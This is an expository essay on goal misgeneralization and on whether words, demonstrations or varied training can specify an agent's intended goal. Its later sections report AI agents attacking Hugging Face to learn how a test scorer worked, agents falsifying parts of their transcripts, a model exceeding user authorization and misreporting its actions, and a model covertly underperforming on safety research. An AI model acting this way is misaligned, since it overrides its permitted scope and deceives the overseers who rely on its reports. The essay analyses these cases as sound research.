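Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, tested whether words can change this bias, using the odd-one-out task that Shanahan and Mitchell described. In the basic version, one of four objects is unique in a single respect, such as colour. The other attributes come in pairs, for example two triangles and two squares, so the agent has to compare all four objects to find the unique one. It earns a reward only for choosing that object.

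During training, a program supplied two kinds of explanation. When the agent came close to an object, the program described the object's attributes. After the agent chose, it explained the result, for example "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". The agent never received these sentences as inputs. It had to produce them as an extra output, and training minimized

L = L_RL + w L_explain,

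where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, L_explain is the error in predicting the words of the explanation, and w is a small weight, about 0.03 in the main experiments. Both losses adjusted the vision and memory networks on which the policy relied. At test time the agent had only the images and its past rewards to go on.

In a two-dimensional world, agents trained with explanations chose correctly 91.3% of the time, compared with 61.9% for agents trained without them. In a three-dimensional room, where an agent often had to remember objects it could no longer see, the scores were 92.7% and 29.5%. Choosing at random among four objects would score 25%. In the two-dimensional world, the agents trained without explanations learned to use position and, to some extent, colour, but hardly learned to use shape or texture.

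The confounded experiment was similar to the worked example above. In training, one object was unique in colour, shape and texture together. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape, a third a unique texture, and the fourth had no unique feature. Some agents trained without explanations, and others trained with explanations that mentioned only one of the three features. Rewards followed the same rule in every condition.

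| Training | Chose the odd colour | Chose the odd shape | Chose the odd texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 55.4% | 24.2% | 15.4% |
| Explanations about colour | 95.5% | – | – |
| Explanations about shape | – | 87.5% | – |
| Explanations about texture | – | – | 86.2% |

The agents without explanations preferred colour. Those with explanations followed the explained feature more than 85% of the time, even when it was texture, the feature agents chose least without explanations. Each condition had only three training runs, but the differences between conditions are far larger than the variation between runs.

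The explanations probably helped these agents by making shape easier for the policy to use, because the network had to represent shape clearly to predict words for it. A person who understood "correct because it is uniquely square" would instead treat the sentence as evidence about the goal, but these agents started with no knowledge of language. In terms of the calculation, the explanations raised the prior for shape and left the likelihoods unchanged. The agents learned to predict the explanations well before they mastered the basic task, which fits this account.

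A program with access to the correct answer generated the explanations. Someone had to choose shape as the intended feature before the program could mention only shape. The experiment therefore shows that words can convey a designer's choice to an agent, but not that an agent with language would make the right choice unaided.

It also doesn't show that the explanations had to be in words. Each colour, shape and texture had its own token, so a list of numbered attributes would have carried much the same information. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that predictions in some other form could probably serve the same purpose if they emphasized the features that matter for the task.

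### Why predicting words worked better than receiving them

Most arguments about language concern instructions to an agent, but Lampinen and colleagues trained their agent to predict explanations. When the agent only received the explanations as inputs, it did no better than without them. When it received the explanations and also had to predict them, it did worse than when it only had to predict them, presumably because it could copy the input without learning anything about the objects.

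They also tried teaching the attributes through instructions. In half of the training episodes, the agent received a word such as "red" and earned a reward for choosing the matching object. In the other half, it received the instruction "find the odd one out". Training with the attribute words did not noticeably improve its performance on the odd-one-out task, although there were only two runs per condition. This counts against the idea that following instructions about colour and shape automatically helps an agent use those features for another goal. But they used the ordinary task, so they didn't test whether such instructions would change which feature an agent follows after confounded training.

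The content of the explanations also mattered, because they helped by singling out the relevant features. Explanations chosen at random, with no connection to the objects present, gave no benefit. Agents learned much more slowly when the explanations described the room but not what the agent was doing. In the two-dimensional world, every agent also learned to reconstruct its images, which provides far more information than a short sentence does, but this was not enough without explanations.

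A further experiment gave agents a way to resolve the ambiguity themselves. Each episode had four trials, and only one feature earned rewards throughout the episode. The agent didn't know which, but in the first three trials it could use a "magic wand" to change one object's colour, shape or texture:

1. At the start of a trial, no object is unique in any respect.
2. The agent changes one attribute, say colour, which makes some object the odd one out.
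3. It chooses that object. A reward means that colour is the feature that counts in this episode, and no reward means that it should try another.
4. In the fourth trial the wand doesn't work, and different objects have the odd colour, shape and texture. The right choice earns 10 points, compared with 1 in the earlier trials.

Agents trained to predict explanations succeeded in 96.9% of the easier episodes and 90.5% of the harder ones, while agents trained without explanations succeeded in about 24% of each. The explanations in training named the feature that counted, but at test time the successful agents had to discover it from their own actions and rewards. This is evidence for a combination of the language and interaction views, because the explanations helped the agents learn how to experiment, and the agents then identified the goal by experimenting. Their success depended on receiving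 rewards during the test, which a household robot may not get.

### Saying what mattered in a demonstration

Demonstrations are ambiguous in the same way as rewards. Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. Alice prefers flights that are cheap, direct and in the daytime, but her choices so far also fit a preference for expensive night flights, as long as they are direct. An assistant that learns this second preference will later book the flight she likes least. Alice could rule out this preference by saying that she wants cheap flights.

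Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, used this idea to train a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards from demonstrations to a reward function that would explain them. If τ is a demonstrated movement and ℓ the instruction that goes with it, the method assumes that

p(τ | ℓ) ∝ exp(Σ r(s | ℓ)),

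where the sum runs over the states s in the movement. People are thus assumed to choose movements with higher total reward more often, and training looks for the reward r that makes the demonstrations most probable.

This reward already takes the instruction as an input, but it can still depend on the wrong things. If the laptop was usually near the person, a robot told to "stay away from the laptop" might learn to avoid the person instead. Hwang and colleagues therefore also used the instruction to limit what the reward could depend on:

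1. The state consists of 19 numbers, which give the positions of the gripper, the person, the laptop and the table, and the gripper's orientation.
2. A large language model reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant (m_j = 1) or irrelevant (m_j = 0). For the laptop instruction, it should mark only the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant.
3. Training adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalizes any change in the reward:

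L_mask = Σ (1 − m_j) |r(s with noise in number j | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|.

4. The total loss is L_IRL + λ L_mask, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

They compared this method with an older one that received the same instructions only as inputs, scoring each by how often its learned reward picked the better of two movements. The new method matched or exceeded the older one across simple and complicated preferences, and the older one needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to reach similar performance. On a real robot arm, the gap in reward between the chosen movement and the best available one was 44.8% smaller with the new method. As in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, words had more effect when training required the network to represent or ignore particular features than when the network only received the words as input.

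This was possible because the researchers had described what each number meant and the language model had learned from text what the words mean, so it could connect "laptop" with the right three numbers. This supports the pretraining view. The model also made mistakes, and the harm they did depended on how the method used its answers. Deleting every number the model marked irrelevant worked poorly, because a wrong mark removed information that the reward needed. Wrong marks did less harm under the penalty, because the demonstrations could still outweigh them.

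Instructions can be ambiguous too. "Stay away", for example, doesn't specify what the robot should avoid. Hwang and colleagues gave a language model the instruction, the demonstration, and the shortest path between the demonstration's start and end points. If the person had steered the arm around a laptop, the model could infer that "stay away" referred to the laptop. It recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. On preferences new to the robot, the full method scored 21.4% higher than the older method trained on the vague instructions. The tests covered only preferences about a single object, so it is unclear how well the method would work when several objects matter.

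### Changing the instruction and keeping the data

Fine-tuning data for language models can also be confounded. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on responses that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training on such data teaches both habits. The researchers then added an instruction to the training prompts, such as "You always speak in Spanish", and left the responses unchanged. When they tested the model without this instruction, it answered in English but still used capital letters.

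Here, naming a feature had the opposite effect from naming one in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment. Agents that had to explain shape learned to follow shape, whereas models told to speak Spanish in training did not adopt Spanish as a general habit. This is probably because the instruction was an input that already accounted for the Spanish, so the model had little reason to change its default language. Nothing in the prompt accounted for the capitals, so the model learned those as a habit. Tan and colleagues similarly propose that the instruction makes the named trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general.

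An untrained network couldn't benefit in this way, because it wouldn't connect the sentence with Spanish before training began. The method lets designers separate two traits that always occur together in their data, but to write the instruction they must first know which trait is unwanted.

### Finding situations that separate the goals

The most direct way to resolve the ambiguity without words is to train the agent in situations where the possible goals require different actions. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it, and randomizing more levels helped more. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in every training level, but only within the rightmost 20% of the level. Their agent then collected coins anywhere in the level, even outside that area.

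A little variety in training isn't always enough to teach the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, placing the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. Designers also have to know what to vary. Coin position is an obvious choice after someone has seen an agent run past a coin, but Shah and colleagues point out that training always has many fixed features and that nobody can list all the relevant ones in advance.

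Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, asked GPT-4 to find the confound in the cheese maze. GPT-4 received a description of the task and examples of the agent's behaviour, and in 80% of queries it identified that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in other places, had GPT-4 judge which of two attempts was better, and trained a reward model on about 1,800 of these comparisons. They used this reward to continue training the agent in the original mazes.

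The agent generalized its goal better for seven of ten sizes of the cheese region, but not when the cheese was always in the same corner. The Bayesian calculation explains this failure. In those mazes, going to the corner and going to the cheese are the same behaviour, so even a perfect reward model would score them equally. GPT-4 had identified the ambiguity, but the agent never trained in a maze where the two goals required different behaviour.

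Once two possible goals have been identified, very little information is enough to choose between them. Armstrong and colleagues developed a method that uses unlabelled images from levels with misplaced coins to produce two reward functions that both fit the original training. In their test, one rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded getting the coin. A person looked at an example image for each and picked the coin, a choice that provided one bit of information and required no words. After further training with this reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent and 65.42% for an agent trained on the average of the two rewards, with no human choice. A company ran this test of its own proprietary algorithm on a single game, so the result is weak evidence about how well the method would find the right candidates elsewhere.

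### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proposed a way to find distinguishing levels without knowing what the wrong goal might be. The method uses regret, the difference between the best possible expected reward in a level θ and what the current policy π earns there:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

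Suppose reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes. A policy that always goes to the corner gets an average reward of about 0.99, so close to the maximum that ordinary training may never correct it. Its regret, the gap between its reward and the best possible reward, is 0 in the usual mazes but about 1 in the rare ones. Minimax-regret training uses an adversary to choose the mazes where the policy's regret is highest, and trains the policy to minimize its regret on them. The agent therefore practises mostly on mazes where going to the corner fails.

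Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two results about policies that come within a small margin ε of the best score on their training objective. If the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one is no greater than ε, a policy can meet the ordinary objective while pursuing the wrong goal. A policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret earns within ε of the maximum reward on any mixture of levels from the same space. The first result shows only that the wrong goal is possible, and which policy training finds still depends on the learner's bias.

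Their experiments used three grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner, in another it was usually on a dish, and the third was a version of keys and chests. Ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing ones in the corner and keys-and-chests worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. An ideal Bayesian learner with perfectly reliable rewards would need only one such level. In the corner world, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. The strongest, which could edit levels and had access to the maximum reward in each, succeeded in all three worlds at every nonzero share they tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

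Nobody knows the maximum reward for most tasks, so a realistic method has to estimate it. One estimate is the highest reward the agent has earned in a level. This worked badly in keys and chests, because an agent that overcollects keys seldom earns a high reward by chance when there are few chests. The method then underestimates the regret in the levels where the agent most needs practice. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training.

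The adversary also has to be able to reach levels that separate the two goals. It had no such levels to select when training contained none and the edits couldn't create any. When the edits could move the cheese out of the corner, the method prevented the failure, even though the original levels never separated the goals. This makes it more powerful than adding random variety, but it still needs a simulator that can produce such levels.

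The reward must also be correct in those situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume it is, but note that a reward function may be wrong in rare cases its designers never considered. For the robot that learned about red mugs, someone would need to create scenes with blue mugs and red bowls and write a reward that distinguishes them. To write that reward, they would have to decide whether the colour or the kind of object matters, which is the same decision that Lampinen and colleagues' explanations conveyed in words.

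## What follows for agents trained only on reward or demonstration

A designer who rewards a robot for fetching red mugs can also tell it whether the colour or the kind of object matters. A robot trained without language gets only the rewards, or recordings of someone fetching mugs. If language gives goals their structure, three conclusions about such agents seem to follow. The first is that they can't have compositional goals at all. The second is that they may have such goals, but nobody can give them a new one. The third is that their goals are harder to predict outside training. Each conclusion needs its own premise, and evidence against one doesn't rule out the others.

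### Whether compositional goals require words

Several experiments indicate that agents can acquire the reusable parts of goals without language, which undermines the claim that a wordless agent can't have compositional goals. Some agents combined "blue" and "square" by Boolean algebra, and others followed logical formulas longer than any they had trained on. Hill and colleagues' wordless agent collected combinations of colour and shape that it had never collected before.

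These results don't show that reward alone teaches an agent the parts of its goals. Designers supplied the parts in the algebra and the formulas, and Hill and colleagues' agent could have succeeded by matching images. A weaker premise is more plausible: rewards from a narrow set of tasks give an agent little reason to learn parts it doesn't need. In Lampinen and colleagues' odd-one-out task, agents trained without explanations hardly learned to use shape or texture. So an agent trained without language may well lack the parts its designers have in mind, but its narrow training explains this better than the lack of language does.

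### Giving a wordless agent a new goal

If an agent has no goal input, people can change its goal only by retraining it with a new reward. But a goal-conditioned policy can receive a new goal without language, as a photograph, a box around the target or a formula. Goals such as "tidy the room" are harder to give without language, because no single photograph expresses them and nobody has written a formal definition of them.

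An agent can also pick up a new goal by watching another agent. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to visit spheres in an order that changed every episode, without giving it any encoding of the order. During training it had a partner that knew the order, and by following it the agent usually visited the spheres correctly on its first try. When the partner used a wrong order, the agent kept following even though its past rewards, which it received as an input, became more and more negative. Demonstration worked as a way to specify goals, but the agent had learned to imitate its partner whether or not this earned reward. An agent that obeyed every spoken instruction would have a similar weakness.

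### Teaching by telling and by showing

How much a learner gets from a demonstration, compared with a sentence, is easier to measure in people. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, had 208 pairs of people play a game in which one taught the other a hidden rule. The learner moved a figure around a screen and collected objects, which were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow. The rule determined which of these eight kinds gained a point and which lost one, and only the teacher could see the values. Each of the ten rounds had the same steps:

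1. The learner studied the screen for 30 seconds, then had 8 seconds to collect objects while the teacher watched.
2. Both players saw the score.
3. The teacher either typed messages to the learner or replayed the round while the learner watched.

After the last round, the learner had to give the value of each kind of object. The simplest rules depended on one feature, such as colour. A harder rule might make solid pink shapes and hollow blue shapes valuable, and the hardest depended on all three features.

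Learners did better overall with language than with demonstration, and the gap grew as the rules became more complex. Sumers and colleagues' regression implies that the odds of a correct answer with language were about 1.2 times those with demonstration for one-feature rules, 2.3 times for two-feature rules and 3.6 times for the hardest rules. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.045).

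A second experiment, with 284 pairs, tested why language helped. Some teachers could see which objects were valuable but not their colour, shape or fill. They could still describe where the valuable objects were, but those positions changed in the next round.

| Rule | Messages from teachers who saw the features | Messages from teachers who didn't | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | Learned well | Learned well by the end, but with low scores on the way | Learned well |
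| Two features | Learned almost as well | Learned much less well | Learned much less well |

Hiding the features made little difference to how well demonstrations worked, because a teacher can show good play without naming anything. When teachers couldn't name the features, their messages led to lower total scores than demonstrations did, even for the simplest rules. Language had an advantage over demonstrations only when the teacher and the learner could refer to the same features.

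*Show or Tell?* (2020), a forerunner of this study, described demonstration as robust but nonspecific. It also found that precise messages had a weakness, since many teachers named the most valuable objects at once but mentioned the worthless ones late or never. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found a similar pattern in artificial agents that devised their own ways of teaching. Demonstration worked better on easy tasks and language on hard ones, and the agents that taught by demonstration failed when data was limited.

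These experiments support using words to specify complicated rules, but a robot is a different kind of learner from Sumers and colleagues' participants, who were fluent in English and already had concepts of pink, hollow and triangle. The rules were also only combinations of features. Sumers and colleagues point out that teachers of dance, sport, cooking and medical procedures often demonstrate, even though these fields have large specialized vocabularies.

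### What a demonstration leaves open

We can count the rules that a demonstration in the game doesn't exclude. Each of the eight kinds of object can be good or bad, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Suppose the teacher collects solid pink squares, solid pink triangles and hollow blue squares. If the learner assumes that everything the teacher collected is good, three values are settled and 2⁵ = 32 rules remain. The other five values stay open because the teacher may have left those objects either because they were bad or because there wasn't time to reach them. The sentence "only solid pink and hollow blue shapes are good" leaves one rule.

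The learner's initial bias determines which of the 32 it chooses, and the people in the experiment were biased toward simple rules. Sumers and colleagues found that people teaching by demonstration thought a two-feature rule was easy to teach, but their learners found it hard to work out.

Prohibitions and rare conditions are especially hard to demonstrate. If nobody puts a metal pan in the microwave in a hundred recordings, there may be a rule against it, or the cooks may never have needed to. Demonstrating "turn off the stove if the pan starts smoking" requires a recording in which a pan starts smoking.

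People can make their demonstrations more informative if they try. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), people moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which were safe. Those who were showing the task to a learner visited a greater variety of safe tiles than those who were just doing it. They also revisited positions more often, 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10. But teachers don't always do this. In Sumers and colleagues' second experiment, 75% of demonstrations earned the highest possible score for the round, so most teachers simply played as well as they could. When a teacher does take detours, a robot that imitates recorded actions would copy them too, so it needs a learning method that treats them as signals about the goal.

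### The argument for storing goals as text

A wordless agent's goals are harder to predict only if a written goal is a good guide to what an agent will do. In 2023 the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in detail that this is true of "language agents", which combine a large language model with files that record the agent's goals, beliefs, plans and observations in ordinary sentences. A program repeatedly sends relevant parts of these files to the model, which writes a plan that the agent carries out. In one simulated town, an agent whose goal was to run in a local election spent the day asking its neighbours for their votes.

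Their argument runs as follows:

1. To train an agent by reward, designers have to express the goal as a mathematical function, and they may get the function wrong. This is reward misspecification. For example, a robot had to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over.
2. Even a correct reward also reinforces whatever accompanies the goal in training. The agent may come to value a means to the goal, such as keys instead of opened chests, or a feature that always appears with it, such as yellow instead of a line.
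3. A language agent receives its goal as a sentence, so nobody has to write a reward function for that goal.
4. The language model has enough common sense to recognize that flipping a brick isn't stacking it, and that spare keys are useless once every chest is open.
5. The agent makes a new plan from the stored sentence in each situation. When the situation changes, the plan changes and the goal stays the same.
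6. If colour and shape always go together in the agent's surroundings, the user can say which one matters.
7. People can read the goal and the plan, so they can predict what the agent will do and stop it if necessary.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini estimate how much this matters. Joseph Carlsmith's estimates imply a probability of about 10% that people would lose control of artificial general intelligence with catastrophic results. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini adjust these estimates for language agents and get 0.05%, or 1.9% under more modest assumptions. Their figures reflect how confident they are in the argument, but don't test it.

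The argument is strongest when training confounds features such as colour and shape, because a sentence can specify which one matters without any new training scenes. But the language model that interprets the sentence was also trained, so the argument holds only if the sentence controls the agent's behaviour, the model interprets it as the user meant it, and reward training hasn't given the model competing tendencies.

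### Whether the agent acts on the goal it was given

Instruction-following robots show that a stated goal may have little control over behaviour. π0.5's internal activations encoded the object named in a changed request, but the robot usually went to the object from its training. Anyone predicting its behaviour from the instruction would usually have been wrong. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that such robots aren't language agents in their sense, because a network trained on demonstrations chooses the movements. They think AI would be much less safe if networks controlled physical actions without first writing out their plans.

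Written plans may also leave out some of what determines an agent's choices. A reader of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's essay pointed out that people plan with beliefs and desires stored in their brains, as well as those they write down, and asked how much of this a written plan could capture. The essay also discusses a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, in which a hint in the prompt biased language models towards an answer, and the models then gave reasons for that answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the prompts in a language agent wouldn't contain such hints, and that they couldn't reproduce the effect with GPT-4.

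They also consider a future language model with its own goals. They reply that such a model would have no reason to give misleading answers, because nobody tells it that its outputs control an agent. They add that its weights stay fixed while the agent runs, so it would have to store any long-term scheme in the agent's memory, where people could read it. This reply fits the systems of 2023 better than more recent agents, which can refer to themselves as agents in their written reasoning and discuss how a test will score them.

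Even when a sentence does affect a language model, the model may pursue a different goal that also fits its examples. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten sample dialogues that evaluated expressions such as x + y − 3. Every expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer in each dialogue asked for both values before it answered. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. But when the user asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user had said 6.

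The example dialogues fitted two goals, asking for whatever is missing and always asking something before answering. The prompt ruled out the second by telling the model to give the value once all the variables were known, but Gopher followed the pattern in the examples. A defender of language agents can reply that Gopher is an old model and that a user could leave out the examples.

That reply doesn't cover InstructGPT, which its developers had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When a user asked how to steal without getting caught, it explained how. Shah and colleagues describe the goal it had learned as being informative even when this does harm. This behaviour came from the model's training and didn't require examples in the prompt.

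### When reward training works against the instructions

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recommended building language agents rather than agents trained by reinforcement learning. But developers now often use reinforcement learning to train the language models inside language agents. A model rewarded for completing tasks may learn to complete them in ways that violate its instructions.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 700 agents took part. The test had unintentionally given many agents tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The agents apparently attacked mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Their reasoning shows they recognized that the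 attack was outside the scope of their tasks and joined in anyway.

A training system that scores completed tasks rewards both doing the task and getting a passing score. Agents usually get a passing score by doing the task, but when the task was impossible, these agents pursued the score. This resembles goal misgeneralization, though there are other explanations. For example, the agents may have interpreted their instructions as ultimately requiring a passing score. METR, the research organization that published the investigation, had already called for inquiries into whether such behaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

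The incident also provides some support for written reasoning, because investigators could study the agents' motives in about 1,300 transcripts. But about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the records. *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that they weren't confident they would have noticed if the model had lied.

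A second case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release. In internal tests, the model tended to go beyond what users had authorized without checking with them, and it didn't always report its actions accurately (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It had also become less likely to leave tasks unfinished (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*). OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was difficult to get a model to push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope.

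One would expect this pattern if training rewarded finishing a task more reliably than it rewarded respecting limits, but OpenAI said it still had to investigate the cause. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

A second-hand account of the earlier GPT-6 Astra links its behavior more specifically to training. Inc. Russia reports that the model sometimes did less than researchers asked on AI safety work and didn't tell them, although it was supposed to refuse openly if it wouldn't help. OpenAI's engineers suspected that safety training had accidentally encouraged this hidden avoidance, and they found a grading tool that scored hidden refusals higher than open ones. They found no evidence that the model was deliberately sabotaging the research.

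If that account is right, a misspecified reward used to train a language agent's model can affect the agent, even though nobody wrote a reward function for the user's request. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini anticipated some of the pressure to use reinforcement learning. They expected language agents to struggle with tasks that require know-how or experimentation, and suggested confining reinforcement learning to separate modules for narrow tasks. They also proposed that a second language model check each plan and block dangerous ones. The 2026 cases are therefore weaker evidence against the design they recommended than against the assumption that any agent with written goals will have that design's advantages.

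These cases also don't show that an agent without language would be more predictable. Such an agent, trained on the same flawed score, would have had the same reason to exploit it and would have left no written reasoning to examine. Text gives people extra evidence about an agent's goals, but they still have to check it against what the agent does.

### Training and testing agents that will run without words

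There are good reasons to run many agents without language. A small controller may be unable to run a language model, and a robot arm that does one job needs no instructions. Designers can still use language when training these agents, vary the rewards and demonstrations, or test what goals the agents have learned.

Language used only in training can make an agent attend to the right features. Lampinen and colleagues used explanations this way to train agents that later received no words. Inoculation prompting also changes what a language model learns, even though users never see the training instruction. The main difficulty is labelling, because somebody has to know which feature matters, and then a person or a program with access to the correct answers has to describe thousands of episodes.

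Sumers and colleagues' second experiment suggests a limit to this approach, because learners gained little from words when the teacher couldn't refer to the relevant features. A person may struggle to describe the pull on a towel that a robot's gripper can sense, and would do better to show the movement and name only what is easy to name. Training with words also doesn't give the finished agent a way to receive new goals.

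More varied training can remove ambiguity about the goal without using language. How practical this is depends on how easily the designers can produce new situations. They can easily move a coin or a piece of cheese in a simulator, but Brohan and colleagues took 17 months to collect their robot demonstrations. Each new situation also needs a correct reward or a demonstrator who knows what to do.

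Some important situations arise only after an agent becomes skilled. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to cut down trees in a grid world where trees regrew faster when more were standing. At first the agent cut so few that there were usually ten trees, and cutting faster always earned more. Once it was good at cutting, it cleared almost all the trees and earned close to nothing for a long time. It eventually learned to hold back when six or fewer trees were left. In a version where a cleared forest couldn't regrow, the agent cleared it and had no chance to learn from the mistake.

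The designers could not have spotted the problem in records of the agent's early experience, because there were always plenty of trees. They would have had to deliberately build scenes with few trees before the agent became skilled enough to make trees scarce itself. For a real robot that can do permanent damage, designers need to build such scenes in simulation, which adds the work of making the simulation accurate.

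Tests that separate the possible goals can show whether the training worked. For a robot that has learned to fetch red mugs, the procedure would be:

1. List the goals that fit the training equally well, such as fetching anything red, fetching any mug and fetching whatever is nearest.
2. Build a scene in which each goal requires a different action, with a red bowl, a blue mug and a nearer green plate.
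3. Check that the robot can pick up all three objects, allowing a little extra training if necessary. Otherwise a lack of skill could look like a preference.
4. Run the scene many times with the objects in different positions, and record which one the robot fetches.

One scene can distinguish between a few possible goals, but a complete check quickly becomes impractical. If a goal can depend on any combination of k yes-or-no features, there are 2ᵏ kinds of object to test. Three features give 8 kinds, as in Sumers and colleagues' game, and ten give 1,024, before the testers vary the room or the lighting. The testers therefore have to guess which features matter, and they can miss the one the robot relies on.

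A good result also applies only to the conditions tested. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) makes this point about new language models, and it applies equally to a robot trained without language. If the robot fetches the wrong object, the test reveals the fault but doesn't correct it. The designers can add the scene to the robot's training, but they will then need different scenes to test whether it has learned the intended goal or only the right response to that scene.
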